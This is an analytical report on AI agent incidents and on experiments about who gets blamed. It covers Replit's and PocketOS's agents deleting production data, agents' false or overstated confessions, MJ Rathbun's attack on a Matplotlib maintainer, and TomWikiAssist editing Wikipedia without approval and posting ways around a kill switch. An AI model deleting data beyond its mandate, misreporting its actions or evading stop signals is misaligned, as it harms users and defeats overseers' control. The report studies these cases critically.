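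Lemkin's agent criticised itself just as harshly. It wrote that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment" and "violated your explicit trust and instructions", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Tom's Hardware reported that it "panicked instead of thinking" and that, when prompted to score its behaviour, it gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophe. Yue's agent told her that she had a right to be upset and that it "directly broke the rule you'd set". The Matplotlib agent also apologised.

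Some of these statements can be compared with other evidence.

| What the agent wrote | Other evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent: a rollback would not work | Lemkin recovered the data, and Replit's documentation said that rollbacks include database changes | False |
| Replit's agent: it panicked when database queries came back empty | A log could confirm the empty results, but not the panic | Partly checkable |
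| Yue's agent: it broke her rule | Her original message contains the rule | True |
| PocketOS's agent: it deleted the volume | Railway confirmed the request and the token | True |
| PocketOS's agent: it violated every principle it was given | The rule it quoted on destructive commands covers only git | Overstated |

The agent's false statement about rollback is a reason to be careful with the admissions Lemkin published, which came from the same agent in the same conversation. The correct answer was in Replit's documentation, where The Stack found it. Fortune reported that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made its answer up or did not know about the recovery options. Either way, nobody should quote such an agent as an authority on its own failure without checking what it said.

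The agents in the table were most accurate about what they had done and which rules existed. An agent can often look these up when someone asks, because its commands and instructions may still be in its context window. Their statements about why they acted and what was possible were either less accurate or impossible to check. Five statements are too few to prove a pattern.

A human confession persuades people partly because the person remembers their reasons and stands to lose by admitting them. These considerations don't easily apply to an agent. It loses nothing by confessing, and its explanation is new text that the model generates in answer to a question, which may supply much of the answer. If compaction did remove Yue's rule, her agent must have learned it again before admitting to breaking it, most obviously from Yue's complaint, in which case the admission would be repeating her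 accusation in the first person.

Researchers have given reasons to distrust these explanations even when they are unprompted. In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue that an agent's behaviour is not reliable evidence of the inner states it would indicate in a person. They take no position on whether agents have an inner life. Their argument is conceptual, and they ran no experiments. They acknowledge that people are unreliable witnesses too, citing a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson on how badly people explain the causes of their own behaviour. So a human's confession and an agent's differ in degree, at least on this point.

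Anthropic's replay of its worst break-in is the more direct test. It suggested that Claude's stated belief that it was in a simulation was at least partly a rationalisation. Claude had stated that belief in its working notes as it acted, and an explanation that an agent writes afterwards for an angry user probably deserves even less trust. However, Anthropic's experiment covered only one incident in depth and does not show that models always get their reasons wrong.

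Someone could test the PocketOS confession in the same way. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would stay within staging. A tester could restart copies of the model from just before the deletion and tell them plainly that the volume held production data. If they mostly left it alone, the guess would look like the real cause. If they deleted it anyway, the confession would be only a plausible story. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to treat the details skeptically for a similar reason, because the chatbot had reported some of them itself.

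The wording of a confession can also point people towards the wrong fix. Lasser-Chere and colleagues discuss Microsoft's explanation in 2023 that long conversations left its Bing chatbot "confused". They suggest that describing a system as a troubled person makes some remedies easier to see than others, but concede they cannot show that different words would have led to different engineering. The three cases here fit the suggestion loosely. Saying that an agent "panicked" implies that it needs calming or reprimanding, but Replit changed the database access.

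Yue's agent saved a permanent rule to its memory file requiring it to show the plan and get explicit approval before acting, and promised that "it won't happen again". The rule is an improvement because text in that file survives compaction. But it is still only an instruction, and it doesn't help when stop messages arrive too late. The promise gives little assurance, since the agent can't guarantee what it will do the next time its context window fills up.

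An agent's admission is therefore reasonable evidence that a rule existed and that the agent broke it, provided that the original instruction or a record written by the infrastructure confirms this. The admission may also suggest a cause, but that needs testing like any other guess. It is very poor evidence of motive or remorse, and it has no bearing on whether the operator took enough care. If anything, the PocketOS confession hurts the operator's case. If the agent quoted its rules correctly, the rules had reached the model, and the company was relying on them to protect a database that the token in its files could delete.

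## "It was right on the merits": defending the work instead of the conduct

Lemkin's, Yue's and Crane's agents all admitted wrongdoing. In early 2026, two other agents answered complaints by defending their work. MJ Rathbun told Shambaugh to "judge the code, not the coder" in the same comment that linked to its attack on him. In *The Interrogation*, a blog post about its block from Wikipedia, TomWikiAssist (2026) wrote that its edits "cited verifiable sources".

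Both replies are justifications, since they deny that the act was wrong, but they don't answer the complaint. Shambaugh had closed the pull request because of who submitted it, and Wikipedia's editors had blocked an account that had no permission to run. The agents stated the merits defence most clearly, while the one operator who supported it had reservations.

### TomWikiAssist

Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software company Covexent, ran the agent TomWikiAssist on OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude. ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026), which summarizes his interview with the news site 404 Media, reports that he asked the agent to contribute to Wikipedia articles it found interesting. He followed its first few edits, then stopped watching closely.

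Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, as long as its editors approve each one and a human supervises it. Nobody had sought approval for this one. According to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), the agent later admitted it disliked how slow the process was.

The account edited pages on AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created articles including "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight". The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest history of what followed. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the style as AI writing and flagged it on 6 March. The agent promptly disclosed that it was an AI agent, and added to its user page that it took responsibility for checking the accuracy and sourcing of everything it wrote.

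An editor then posted a string of characters meant to trigger the safety features of systems built on Claude. Editors called this a kill switch, and the agent did stop posting. Ilyas Lebleu, who edits under the name Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk page, the discussion page attached to an account. Less than a week later, Lebleu asked the agent there what it had been for. The agent answered at length and volunteered its operator's full name. When Lebleu asked whether Jacobs had told it to edit Wikipedia, the agent replied that he had set a general direction, that it had picked the articles, and that he had not reviewed the edits before they went live. An editor posted the string again, but this time it had no effect.

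Instead, the agent wrote a complaint headed "Conduct concerns". It cited Wikipedia's civility rule because the editor had called it a "clanker", an insult for robots. It described the string as harassment and the questions about its operator as a personal attack. The block prevented it from filing the complaint formally, so it asked any uninvolved editor to do so. An administrator then took away its talk page access.

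The agent moved to its blog, where it called the block "Fair" in a 12 March post, *The Interrogation*, but objected that editors had "barely mentioned" the edits and had asked about the agent itself. It left out the complaint about its conduct, as The Wikipedian noted. It also posted on Moltbook about the string and how to get around it.

One of the agent's objections, that Lebleu's question about Jacobs was "not a policy question", is weaker than it looks. The site requires a human to supervise every bot, so asking whether a human was supervising this one is a policy question. The agent partly conceded this further down, where it called wanting to find a responsible human "a reasonable thing to want".

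### What Jacobs said, and the changed code

Jacobs came close to defending the agent's work on its merits when he told 404 Media why he started it. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) quotes him as saying that "there was a bunch of important stuff missing from wikipedia" and that he thought the agent could "do a decent job of adding it". He called the ban an "overreaction", and objected to the kill switch and to editors' attempts to find out who he was. But ForkLog also reports that he didn't mind editors wanting to block the agent, that he had worried it would make mistakes, and that he found some of its articles quite strange.

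That last admission seriously weakens the defence. Jacobs was the person best placed to vouch for the articles, but he had not read them before publication and did not like all of them afterwards. The agent had promised to verify its own work, but an editor who doubts the agent has little reason to rely on that promise.

In a second interview, he talked more about the critics than about the work. The headline in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) quotes him as "surprised how upset some people got", and he described people as "quite disoriented and terrified", though he said he was trying to empathise. According to the summary in Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, he thought the community was burying its head in the sand about new tools. This fits a mild form of what Scott and Lyman call condemnation of the condemners.

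Jacobs also told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" the agent write about its Wikipedia experience. Tom's Guide's *'I'm being censored'* restated this as a human having "directed the AI to generate these 'protests'", which is a stronger claim than anything Jacobs is quoted as saying. If he did suggest the topic, the agent could still have come up with every argument, but the story that it felt wronged and started blogging entirely by itself would be false.

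The evidence about the kill switch is more awkward for Jacobs. The editor whom the agent had accused went through the code's change history on GitHub to find out why the string had worked once and then failed. According to The Wikipedian, the editor found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. The newsletter had contacted the person it believed to be the operator but had not received a reply when it published.

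If the editor read the record correctly, somebody kept the agent resistant to being stopped after Wikipedia's volunteers had stopped it. There could be an innocent explanation, because a string that any stranger can post to silence an agent is a security weakness, and a careful operator would want to fix it. The agent may even have proposed the fix, given what it wrote on Moltbook. But an operator who fixes an agent during a dispute knows about the dispute, so from then on "he learned about the edits when everyone else did" is a weak defense. The agent's statement that the string "doesn't affect my responses" was true, at most, of the second attempt.

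### Which rule the agent broke

Press reports differ on the order of events, and the order affects how strong the merits defence is. The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) both date the account's first edits to the first week of March 2026. So the agent had probably been editing for days when the volunteers flagged it, although in a post quoted by Gizmodo it claimed to have been at it "for weeks". The block came after the flag, and the agent was complaining about the block by 12 March. Wikipedia's editors adopted their general ban on AI-written text on 20 March, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

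The block came before the new policy. Malwarebytes dated the ban to March 2025, a year too early, and Tom's Guide told the story as if the policy had led to the block.

Lebleu's stated reason was that bots need approval, a rule much older than language models. In January 2024, a Wikipedia editor called another account that was making automated edits without approval "an easy case" for a block. The new articles also broke a guideline of 24 November 2025 against using language models to generate articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025).

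Wikipedia's approval rule applies even to a twenty-line script that fixes commas, so an agent blocked for running without approval can't complain that Wikipedia was rejecting good text because a model wrote it. An agent blocked under the March policy could have made that complaint.

The March policy does reject text based on its origin. It prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with exceptions for copy-editing one's own writing and for translation. Beutler Ink reports that the vote was 40 to 2 and that TomWikiAssist was not the reason for it. The argument had been going on for months. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) quotes Lebleu, who proposed the policy, on "holdouts of cautious optimism turning to genuine worry".

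### The rejected Matplotlib change

MJ Rathbun's pull request is a better test of the merits defence because the work was small and anyone could measure it. Matplotlib often arranges lists of numbers side by side as columns. One function from NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work, does this by interleaving the numbers in memory. Another copies each list as a block and then presents the result turned on its side, which is quicker. The agent replaced the first function with the second in a few places.

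The claimed gain was real but tiny. The time fell from 36.47 to 27.67 millionths of a second in one benchmark and from 20.63 to 13.18 in another. The pull request called these 24% and 36% faster. In *Comment on AI agent writes blog post to shame a developer*, a commenter named nimble pointed out that those are reductions in time, and that the increases in speed are 32% and 57%. If anything, the agent undersold its change. More importantly, nimble noted that the agent had copied the figures from the issue, the post in which the project described the task, so it had supplied no evidence of its own that the change helped.

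The first version of the code also seems to have failed the project's automated tests. On 10 February, the day before the attack, the agent published a post titled *First Open Source Contribution* under its GitHub name, crabby-rathbun (2026). It wrote that "mechanical replacements are dangerous", because the functions behave differently for some shapes of data, and that it should have tested its code before submitting it. The code was passing the tests by the time the agent published the post.

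Shambaugh later wrote that the maintainers had discussed the idea further and decided that the gain was too fragile, and varied too much between machines, to be worthwhile. So they would have rejected the code under a "judge the code" standard too, whoever had written it. This doesn't reflect especially badly on the agent, since the idea was the project's own.

The project had labelled the task "Good first issue", which marks easy work for newcomers. Shambaugh said he had spent longer describing and benchmarking it than he would have needed to make the change himself. The task was meant to give a person practice at contributing, which an agent's code could not do, however good it was. The agent's list of next steps from 10 February included looking for more tasks with the same label.

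### Three separate questions

A merits defence treats three separate questions about an agent's conduct as one: whether its output was good, whether it was allowed to act, and whether it responded acceptably when somebody refused the work. A plumber who enters a stranger's house without permission and mends the tap has done good work, but he still had no right to be there. Nor would the repair excuse him if he then put up posters calling the householder ungrateful.

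A useful comparison is HagermanBot, an older Wikipedia bot that added missing signatures to comments on discussion pages. According to reframe[Tech], it both worked as intended and had approval from the Bot Approvals Group, but some editors still resented being told, in effect, how to sign their own comments.

| Case | Was the output good? | Was the agent or bot allowed to act? | How did it, or its operator, respond to objections? |
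|---|---|---|---|
| TomWikiAssist | Mixed. "Long Bets" was a competent summary, but Jacobs found some articles strange. | No. It had no bot approval, and a guideline forbade the new articles. | It complained about editors and published ways round the kill switch. The operator apparently changed its code. |
| MJ Rathbun | The code worked, but the maintainers decided it wasn't worth having. | No. The task was for human newcomers. | It published a personal attack. |
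| HagermanBot | Yes | Yes | Its programmer altered it whenever a problem came up. |

The two agents did not behave equally badly after being refused. TomWikiAssist asked for someone to review a moderator's conduct, which is a normal request from a blocked user, and it did so on its own page and cited actual rules. Treating that like an essay about a volunteer's insecurities would be harsh. Teaching other agents how to ignore a stop signal is harder to defend.

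The quality of the articles does affect blame, because an unauthorised article full of invented sources would have harmed readers, whereas an accurate one mostly takes up some of editors' time. If the articles were accurate, Jacobs has less harm to answer for, but they were still unauthorised.

### Are rules about origin fair?

The agents' supporters have a better argument than either agent made. An encyclopedia exists for its readers, and a reader who needs an article on scalable oversight is no worse off because a model wrote it, provided that it is right. The new policy's stated reason is that AI text "often violates" Wikipedia's content rules. That is a claim about AI text in general, so the policy rejects good text because other AI text is bad, and people normally object to being judged by their group in this way.

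Wikipedia has also long accepted automated work. One early bot started most of the site's articles on American towns from census data. People have argued for nearly as long about whether bots should count as contributors. *Critical Point of View*, a collection of essays on Wikipedia edited by Lovink and Tkacz, describes an editor called Tawker who restored his bot's nomination statement after others deleted it and passionately defended the bot's right to stand.

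Such a rule may also catch agents that disclose what they are and miss those that hide it. Lebleu told 404 Media that editors had been lucky that TomWikiAssist was open about what it was, and that other agents have a reason to hide because disclosure gets them banned. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and used home internet connections to disguise its location.

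The communities mostly reply by pointing to who has to check the work. "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," Lebleu told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Anyone with an agent can now produce text with almost no effort, but a volunteer still has to open the sources and see whether they support it. 404 Media quotes a complaint that "editors were being overwhelmed". Nobody can know that an article is good until somebody has checked it, so an operator who says "judge it on its merits" is asking for more of the volunteers' scarce time. If most of what arrives is bad, the occasional good article may not justify the hours spent finding it.

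This reply seems right for now, but it depends on facts that could change. If agents' work became reliable enough, or if checking took as little effort as writing, a rule based on the average would lose most of its support.

The other reply, about consent, would still hold in that case. Barkeep49, an experienced editor, told Adair, "It's important to Wikipedians that our content be written by humans". Volunteers can decide what kind of project they want to give their time to, even if that means turning away good work. It's fair to object that some forty editors decided this for a site that people all over the world read, and Jacobs may be right that they will have to revisit it. But they decided in public, and they can change their minds the same way.

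Jacobs could have made his case before the agent's first edit by applying for bot approval. The quality of the agent's work would have been directly relevant to that application, as would who was going to check it.

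## What experiments show about who gets blamed

It is hard to tell from press coverage whether Jacobs, Crane or MJ Rathbun's operator persuaded anybody. Researchers can test such explanations more directly with vignettes, which are short invented stories. Each group of participants reads a version that differs in one detail, such as whether a person or an AI made a mistake. If the groups assign blame differently, that detail is probably the reason.

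### A mock jury that could blame the AI

The experiment closest to the public incidents is a mock trial. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented lawsuits over harm involving generative AI. Participants first had to pass a test on legal fault, which is close to negligence but also requires that the harm would probably not have happened without the conduct at issue.

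Each participant judged two of four cases:

- A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer uses one to convince her husband that someone has kidnapped her.
- A man with a kidney condition ignores an AI's advice to see a doctor, and ends up in hospital after following a friend's suggestion to fast.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI, which later reproduces parts of it for strangers.
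- A restaurant owner gives an AI the password to a server he shares with a neighbour's electronics shop, and asks it to fix his slow website. The AI finds the server full, assumes that order data more than a week old is irrelevant and deletes it without asking. The neighbour, who had ignored two emails recommending free backups, loses $100,000.

The last case resembles PocketOS. In the study, the "deployer" is the company that built and offers the AI, and the "user" is the person who gave it the task. The restaurant owner is therefore in roughly Lemkin's position, and the company in Replit's.

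In phase one, participants divided 100 points of fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and in phase two participants divided the points among the other three. In phase three, they learned how fault translates into money and divided the points a final time, with a calculator on the screen.

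Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Participants gave the AI some fault in 97 of 389 individual verdicts. They did so most often in the novel (40%) and data-loss (37%) cases, where the company's product had helped cause the harm, and less often in the kidnapping (16%) and fasting (just under 10%) cases.

Participants who blamed the AI did not all see it as independent. One gave it 65% of the fault for the deletion because it had acted "without checking with anyone first", more or less accepting that the agent had made the decision. Another gave it 35% but also considered who had allowed the deletion, writing that the AI "can only do that if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

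### Where the AI's share went

If an AI is like an employee, the company should take on the AI's share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues use this idea as a benchmark without fully endorsing it. They call the shift of fault from the AI to the victim or the user "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways, which differ in the case of one participant, P033.

| Fault in the novel case | Victim | Company | User | AI |
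|---|---|---|---|---|
| P033's answer in phase one | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Benchmark 1: the company takes the AI's whole share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Benchmark 2: every other share grows in proportion | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
| P033's answer in phase two | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Absolute leakage compares phase two with the first benchmark. The victim has 15 more points and the user has 10 more, so 25 points leaked. That is more than the 15 points the AI originally had, because P033 also took 10 points off the company.

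Proportional leakage uses the second benchmark, which divides each phase-one share by 0.85 because the humans and the company originally had 85 of the 100 points. The victim's share is 13.2 points above this benchmark and the user's is 3.8 points above, for a total of about 17.

Two other participants started from the same numbers. P167 gave the AI's 15 points to the company, so there was no absolute leakage. P099 answered 12, 47 and 41, which counts as 8 points of absolute leakage but no proportional leakage, because P099 scaled up everyone's share.

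Absolute leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 verdicts that blamed the AI (73%). Proportional leakage occurred in 26 of 95 (27%), excluding two verdicts that had given the AI all the fault and so left nothing to rescale. The higher figure depends heavily on the view that the company should take on all of the AI's share of the blame. The lower figure is better evidence that people redirect blame towards the user or victim.

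No control group repeated the task with the AI still on the list, so both figures may partly reflect participants simply changing their minds between phases. They can't have forgotten their first answers, because the survey displayed them.

For someone in the restaurant owner's position, then, blaming the AI may bring only temporary relief. On the absolute measure, jurors shifted some of the AI's blame to the user in 48 of the 97 verdicts, and in 17 of those they also shifted some to the victim. The company fared better, because jurors who faulted its product often assigned part of that fault to someone else.

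Phase three tested whether the money at stake changes jurors' verdicts. Some legal rules have a cutoff, such as one under which a victim with half the fault or more gets nothing. Jurors rarely shifted their percentages to get the victim past the cutoff, contrary to what Nguyen and colleagues expected. When jurors knew about the cutoff, 10 of 258 verdicts crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 when they did not. No single rule had a clear effect, although pooling the rules showed a small shift of 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour.

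The few people whose answers crossed the payment threshold did not mention money in their explanations. One cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to be paid, but repeated the reasons from the previous round. So people's explanations of their blame judgements need checking, as the agents' confessions did.

### The path model of blame

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the path model, a theory of how people assign blame that the psychologist Bertram Malle and two colleagues published in 2014. In this model, people first ask whether someone caused the harm, and then whether they did so intentionally. If the harm was unintentional, the amount of blame depends on whether the person was obliged to prevent it and whether they could have.

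The mock jurors answered yes-or-no questions about each of these factors, and their answers determined each party's rank. Parties that did not cause the harm ranked lowest, and those that caused it intentionally ranked highest. Parties that caused it unintentionally ranked in between, and higher within that range if they had an obligation to prevent the harm, the capacity to do so, or both.

In phase two, the model was fairly good at predicting which party would get more blame but poor at predicting how much. When two parties had both caused harm unintentionally, the one the model ranked higher received at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. Parties with identical answers should have received similar shares, but their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance.

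It also helps show what each excuse leaves out. An operator who says "the agent decided" mainly denies intention, and one who says "I told it to stop" denies the capacity to prevent the harm. Neither excuse addresses whether the operator had an obligation to prevent it, and an operator who connected an agent to other people's data usually did.

### A human with an AI teammate

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people hold a human more responsible when the human's teammate is an AI. Across four studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that processes bank loans. An internal audit found that the team had made a mistake, but participants weren't told which member was at fault. They then divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 (all on the teammate) to 100 (all on the human they were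 judging).

| Study and mistake | Whom participants judged | Score with an AI teammate | Score with a human teammate | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | Themselves | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2: falsified finances | An employee | About 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2: filing error | An employee | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 3: loans too large to repay | Themselves | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| 4: discrimination | An employee | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
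| 4: discrimination | Themselves | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

The effect size d is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

The effect also appears when people judge themselves, which is surprising because people normally try to avoid blame. Nyilasy and colleagues propose that people see an AI as having little freedom to act, so they treat the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. In the second study, participants' ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point difference between the teams. But the researchers measured perceived autonomy without varying it, so they can't show that it caused the difference. They also tested two rival explanations, that working with an AI threatens people's self-worth and that people see less of a mind in an AI, but neither accounted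 for the effect.

These results don't show that people always blame the human more than the AI. In the first study, participants with an AI teammate took slightly less than half of the responsibility. Their answers also varied more than those of participants with a human teammate, which suggests that they disagreed about how to treat an AI. The slider had only two ends, so nobody could blame the bank or the company that supplied the AI.

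Even so, the pattern resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, as does a result from *Don't blame me* (2026). In that experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations, while an AI limited them to six, four, two or one possible responses. The number of options made no difference to how responsible they thought the AI or its developer was. A company might therefore not be blamed more when its software leaves an employee only one option.

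### Who chose the harmful means

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants explicitly who had made each decision. In the basic story, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI does so by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100, so blaming one did not automatically clear the other. In a second study, participants read one of three versions of the story.

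| Version | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the AI to hack bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

The best experimental support for "the agent decided" is that the user's blame dropped by 37 points once the AI had chosen the means. But the user still scored around 50 after making an innocent request, so the excuse reduces blame without removing it. It made no difference whether the AI had also chosen the goal, so an operator who stresses the agent's independence may gain little once the audience accepts that it picked the method.

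People treat an AI's choice somewhat differently from a person's. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack, the human's blame was 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025), a philosophical paper on robot errors with no experiment of its own, cites an older study with a similar result. People in that study blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as a human, but a non-autonomous one about as much as the surroundings. The paper also cites a contrary result, in which partners who seemed to have less agency got more of the responsibility.

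Two further variations lowered the user's blame. One added a developer who had skipped security tests that might have revealed the problem. Blame ratings for the user fell and those for the AI barely changed, even though this version also stated that the user had left the AI unsupervised. The other described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28 in this version.

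If that result holds up, an operator could look better by describing the agent as a model, a harness and a set of tools, without having been any more careful. The result needs to be replicated, though, because Carro and Lagnado compared groups they had recruited for separate studies.

### Vague instructions and cheating

If audiences judge someone less harshly for not naming the harmful means, people have a reason to leave those means unnamed. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how people behave when they can avoid naming them. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a simple program.

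When people reported die rolls themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to give a program an exact rule for each roll, such as "if it shows 2, report 6". About half were honest when they picked example data to train the program, and only about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The figures were very similar in a second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate.

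The 15% figure uses a somewhat strict measure of honesty. Only the setting at the far end of the seven-setting dial counted as honest, so even a slight turn towards profit counted as partial cheating. The main pattern held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories. They think vague interfaces encourage cheating because people can get a dishonest result without telling the machine to be dishonest.

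Operators of current agents mostly write instructions in ordinary language, and the results for such instructions are less alarming. When 390 people wrote instructions for the same game, about a quarter asked for cheating, and they asked machines to cheat no more often than humans. In a similar experiment on reporting taxable income, participants asked for slightly more cheating from machines. It isn't clear which condition a real operator resembles, because an instruction like "Respond how you want" is in ordinary language but leaves nearly as much unspecified as the dial does.

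Humans and language models differed more in how often they obeyed. Human assistants carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though complying earned them more. Language models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die game. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer models may refuse more or less often. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's message.

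*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating made people behave better in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avert a shared loss. The die game may have produced the opposite result because it rewarded individuals for cheating.

In most of the incidents, carelessness is a more likely problem than cheating. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study in which people who trusted a self-driving system more were less likely to stay alert enough to take over, although they generally said they accepted responsibility for the car. An operator can sincerely accept responsibility for an agent, as Yue did, and still not be ready to stop it.

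Participants in Köbis and colleagues' study could earn at most 60 cents from the die reports and did not have to explain themselves to anyone, so their behaviour is weak evidence about any particular operator's motives. But the results count against treating "I never told it to do that" as evidence of good intentions, because many participants who wanted a dishonest result avoided asking for it explicitly.

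### Blaming software instead of staff

A company that blames an algorithm rather than an employee for an error is saying roughly "the agent decided". In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) studied how customers react to algorithmic errors, years before the current agents. In one experiment, 403 people read about an investment firm, and in some versions an error had lost its customers money. People rated the firm higher on average when a computer program had made the error (4.55) than when a manager had (3.63). When there was no error, whether the firm relied on algorithms or people did not significantly affect its rating.

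In another experiment, 157 participants could donate part of their $1.50 fee through an electronics retailer that had run a charity campaign with a slogan about the "Chinese virus". They gave an average of 21 cents if algorithms had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had.

Participants who had read about an algorithm evidently assumed that people were behind the software. Asked to rate from 1 to 7 how far a human at the retailer had caused the error, they answered 5.8 on average, compared with 6.3 among those who had read about managers. They still judged the company less harshly than the second group did.

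Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi argue that an algorithm seems less able to intend things, so people hold it less responsible and resent the company less. They found that people reacted more harshly when the algorithm had a name or other human features, when it learned by itself, when it did a task that calls for judgement, or when it interacted with customers. A typical agent in 2026 meets most of these conditions, so a company that blames its agent may get less sympathy than the 2021 figures suggest.

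*When Algorithms Go Bad*, their summary for marketers, recommends that companies publicise any technological supervision of an algorithm, because customers react less negatively when they know about it. But Srinivasan told Brooks, in *Sorry, Siri*, that if humans do the supervising, "it may be wiser to not publicize it." That may protect the brand, but it would also keep outsiders from knowing about the people who could have prevented the harm.

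These experiments come close to testing the first move, but participants learned from the story itself that an algorithm was at fault, not from a company with a reason to say so.

In most experiments that vary the excuse, the AI system gives it rather than the operator. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, reports that people reacted badly when a system blamed its user, and that flat denials did not restore trust. In one study, a system that denied fault came across as thoughtless. People may react differently to an operator's excuses, since they could expect more honesty from a human or have more sympathy for one.

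*How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* reports that users reacted differently to a failure depending on whether they thought the system was an "AI" or an "algorithm", but the difference disappeared when they also received an explanation. An explanation can therefore change people's reactions, although the study did not test an operator blaming its own agent.

### Why the findings conflict

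Nyilasy and colleagues found that people hold a human more responsible when the human's teammate is an AI than when it is another person, while Carro and Lagnado found that people blame the AI more than its user. These results are compatible because only the second study compares a human with an AI in the same story. The bank stories in the first study also leave open who made the mistake, while the hacking stories in the second make it clear. People may blame the human by default when they can't tell who was at fault, and blame the AI when they are sure it chose the harmful act. If so, saying "the agent decided" helps an operator only if the audience believes it, and an unsupported claim could leave the operator worse off than the hacking results imply.

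Blame also depends on whom participants are judging. Making an AI seem more independent helped the user in Carro and Lagnado's experiments, but Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that customers were harsher on a company whose algorithm seemed more autonomous. The obvious difference is that the company had chosen and deployed the algorithm, while the user had only asked for money. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, cites a study in which people held a robot less responsible than a human for a service failure but held the company more responsible. In another study it cites, discrimination by an algorithm made people less inclined to blame the organisation but still lowered their opinion of it, so a company that avoids blame might still lose customers.

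Researchers disagree about whether seeing a mind in an AI makes people blame it more. Joo (2024), in *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, found that it does, and warned that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. Among Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors, blame for the AI had almost no relation to how much planning or feeling they saw in AI systems (correlations of about 0.1). But Nguyen and colleagues asked jurors about the AI systems they used in daily life, not the one on trial, which could explain the weak correlations.

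People may also divide moral blame differently from payment. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. Blaming a machine is easy when nobody has to pay, but once the mock jurors learned that the AI could not be liable, they had to decide whose share would grow, and they disagreed.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Stuart and Kneer as finding fairly similar blame for a human, a group and a robot, while Carro and Lagnado cite the same study as finding less blame for the robot. Presumably the difference in blame was small enough to support either reading, which is a reason not to rely on any single result.

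### What vignettes leave out

In all these stories, a neutral narrator tells readers what happened. After a real incident, people hear what happened from someone who stands to gain, and often hear a different version later. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation after six weeks, and Amazon and the *Financial Times* never agreed on the facts. The experiments can't show how much an operator loses when its account is corrected, or whether most people have stopped paying attention by then.

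The participants also differ from the people whose reactions matter most to an operator. Most were paid volunteers in English-speaking countries, with nothing at stake. Customers who turned up to collect a car and found no booking might be less forgiving. Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors did not discuss the case with one another, as real jurors must, and all of them had a university degree.

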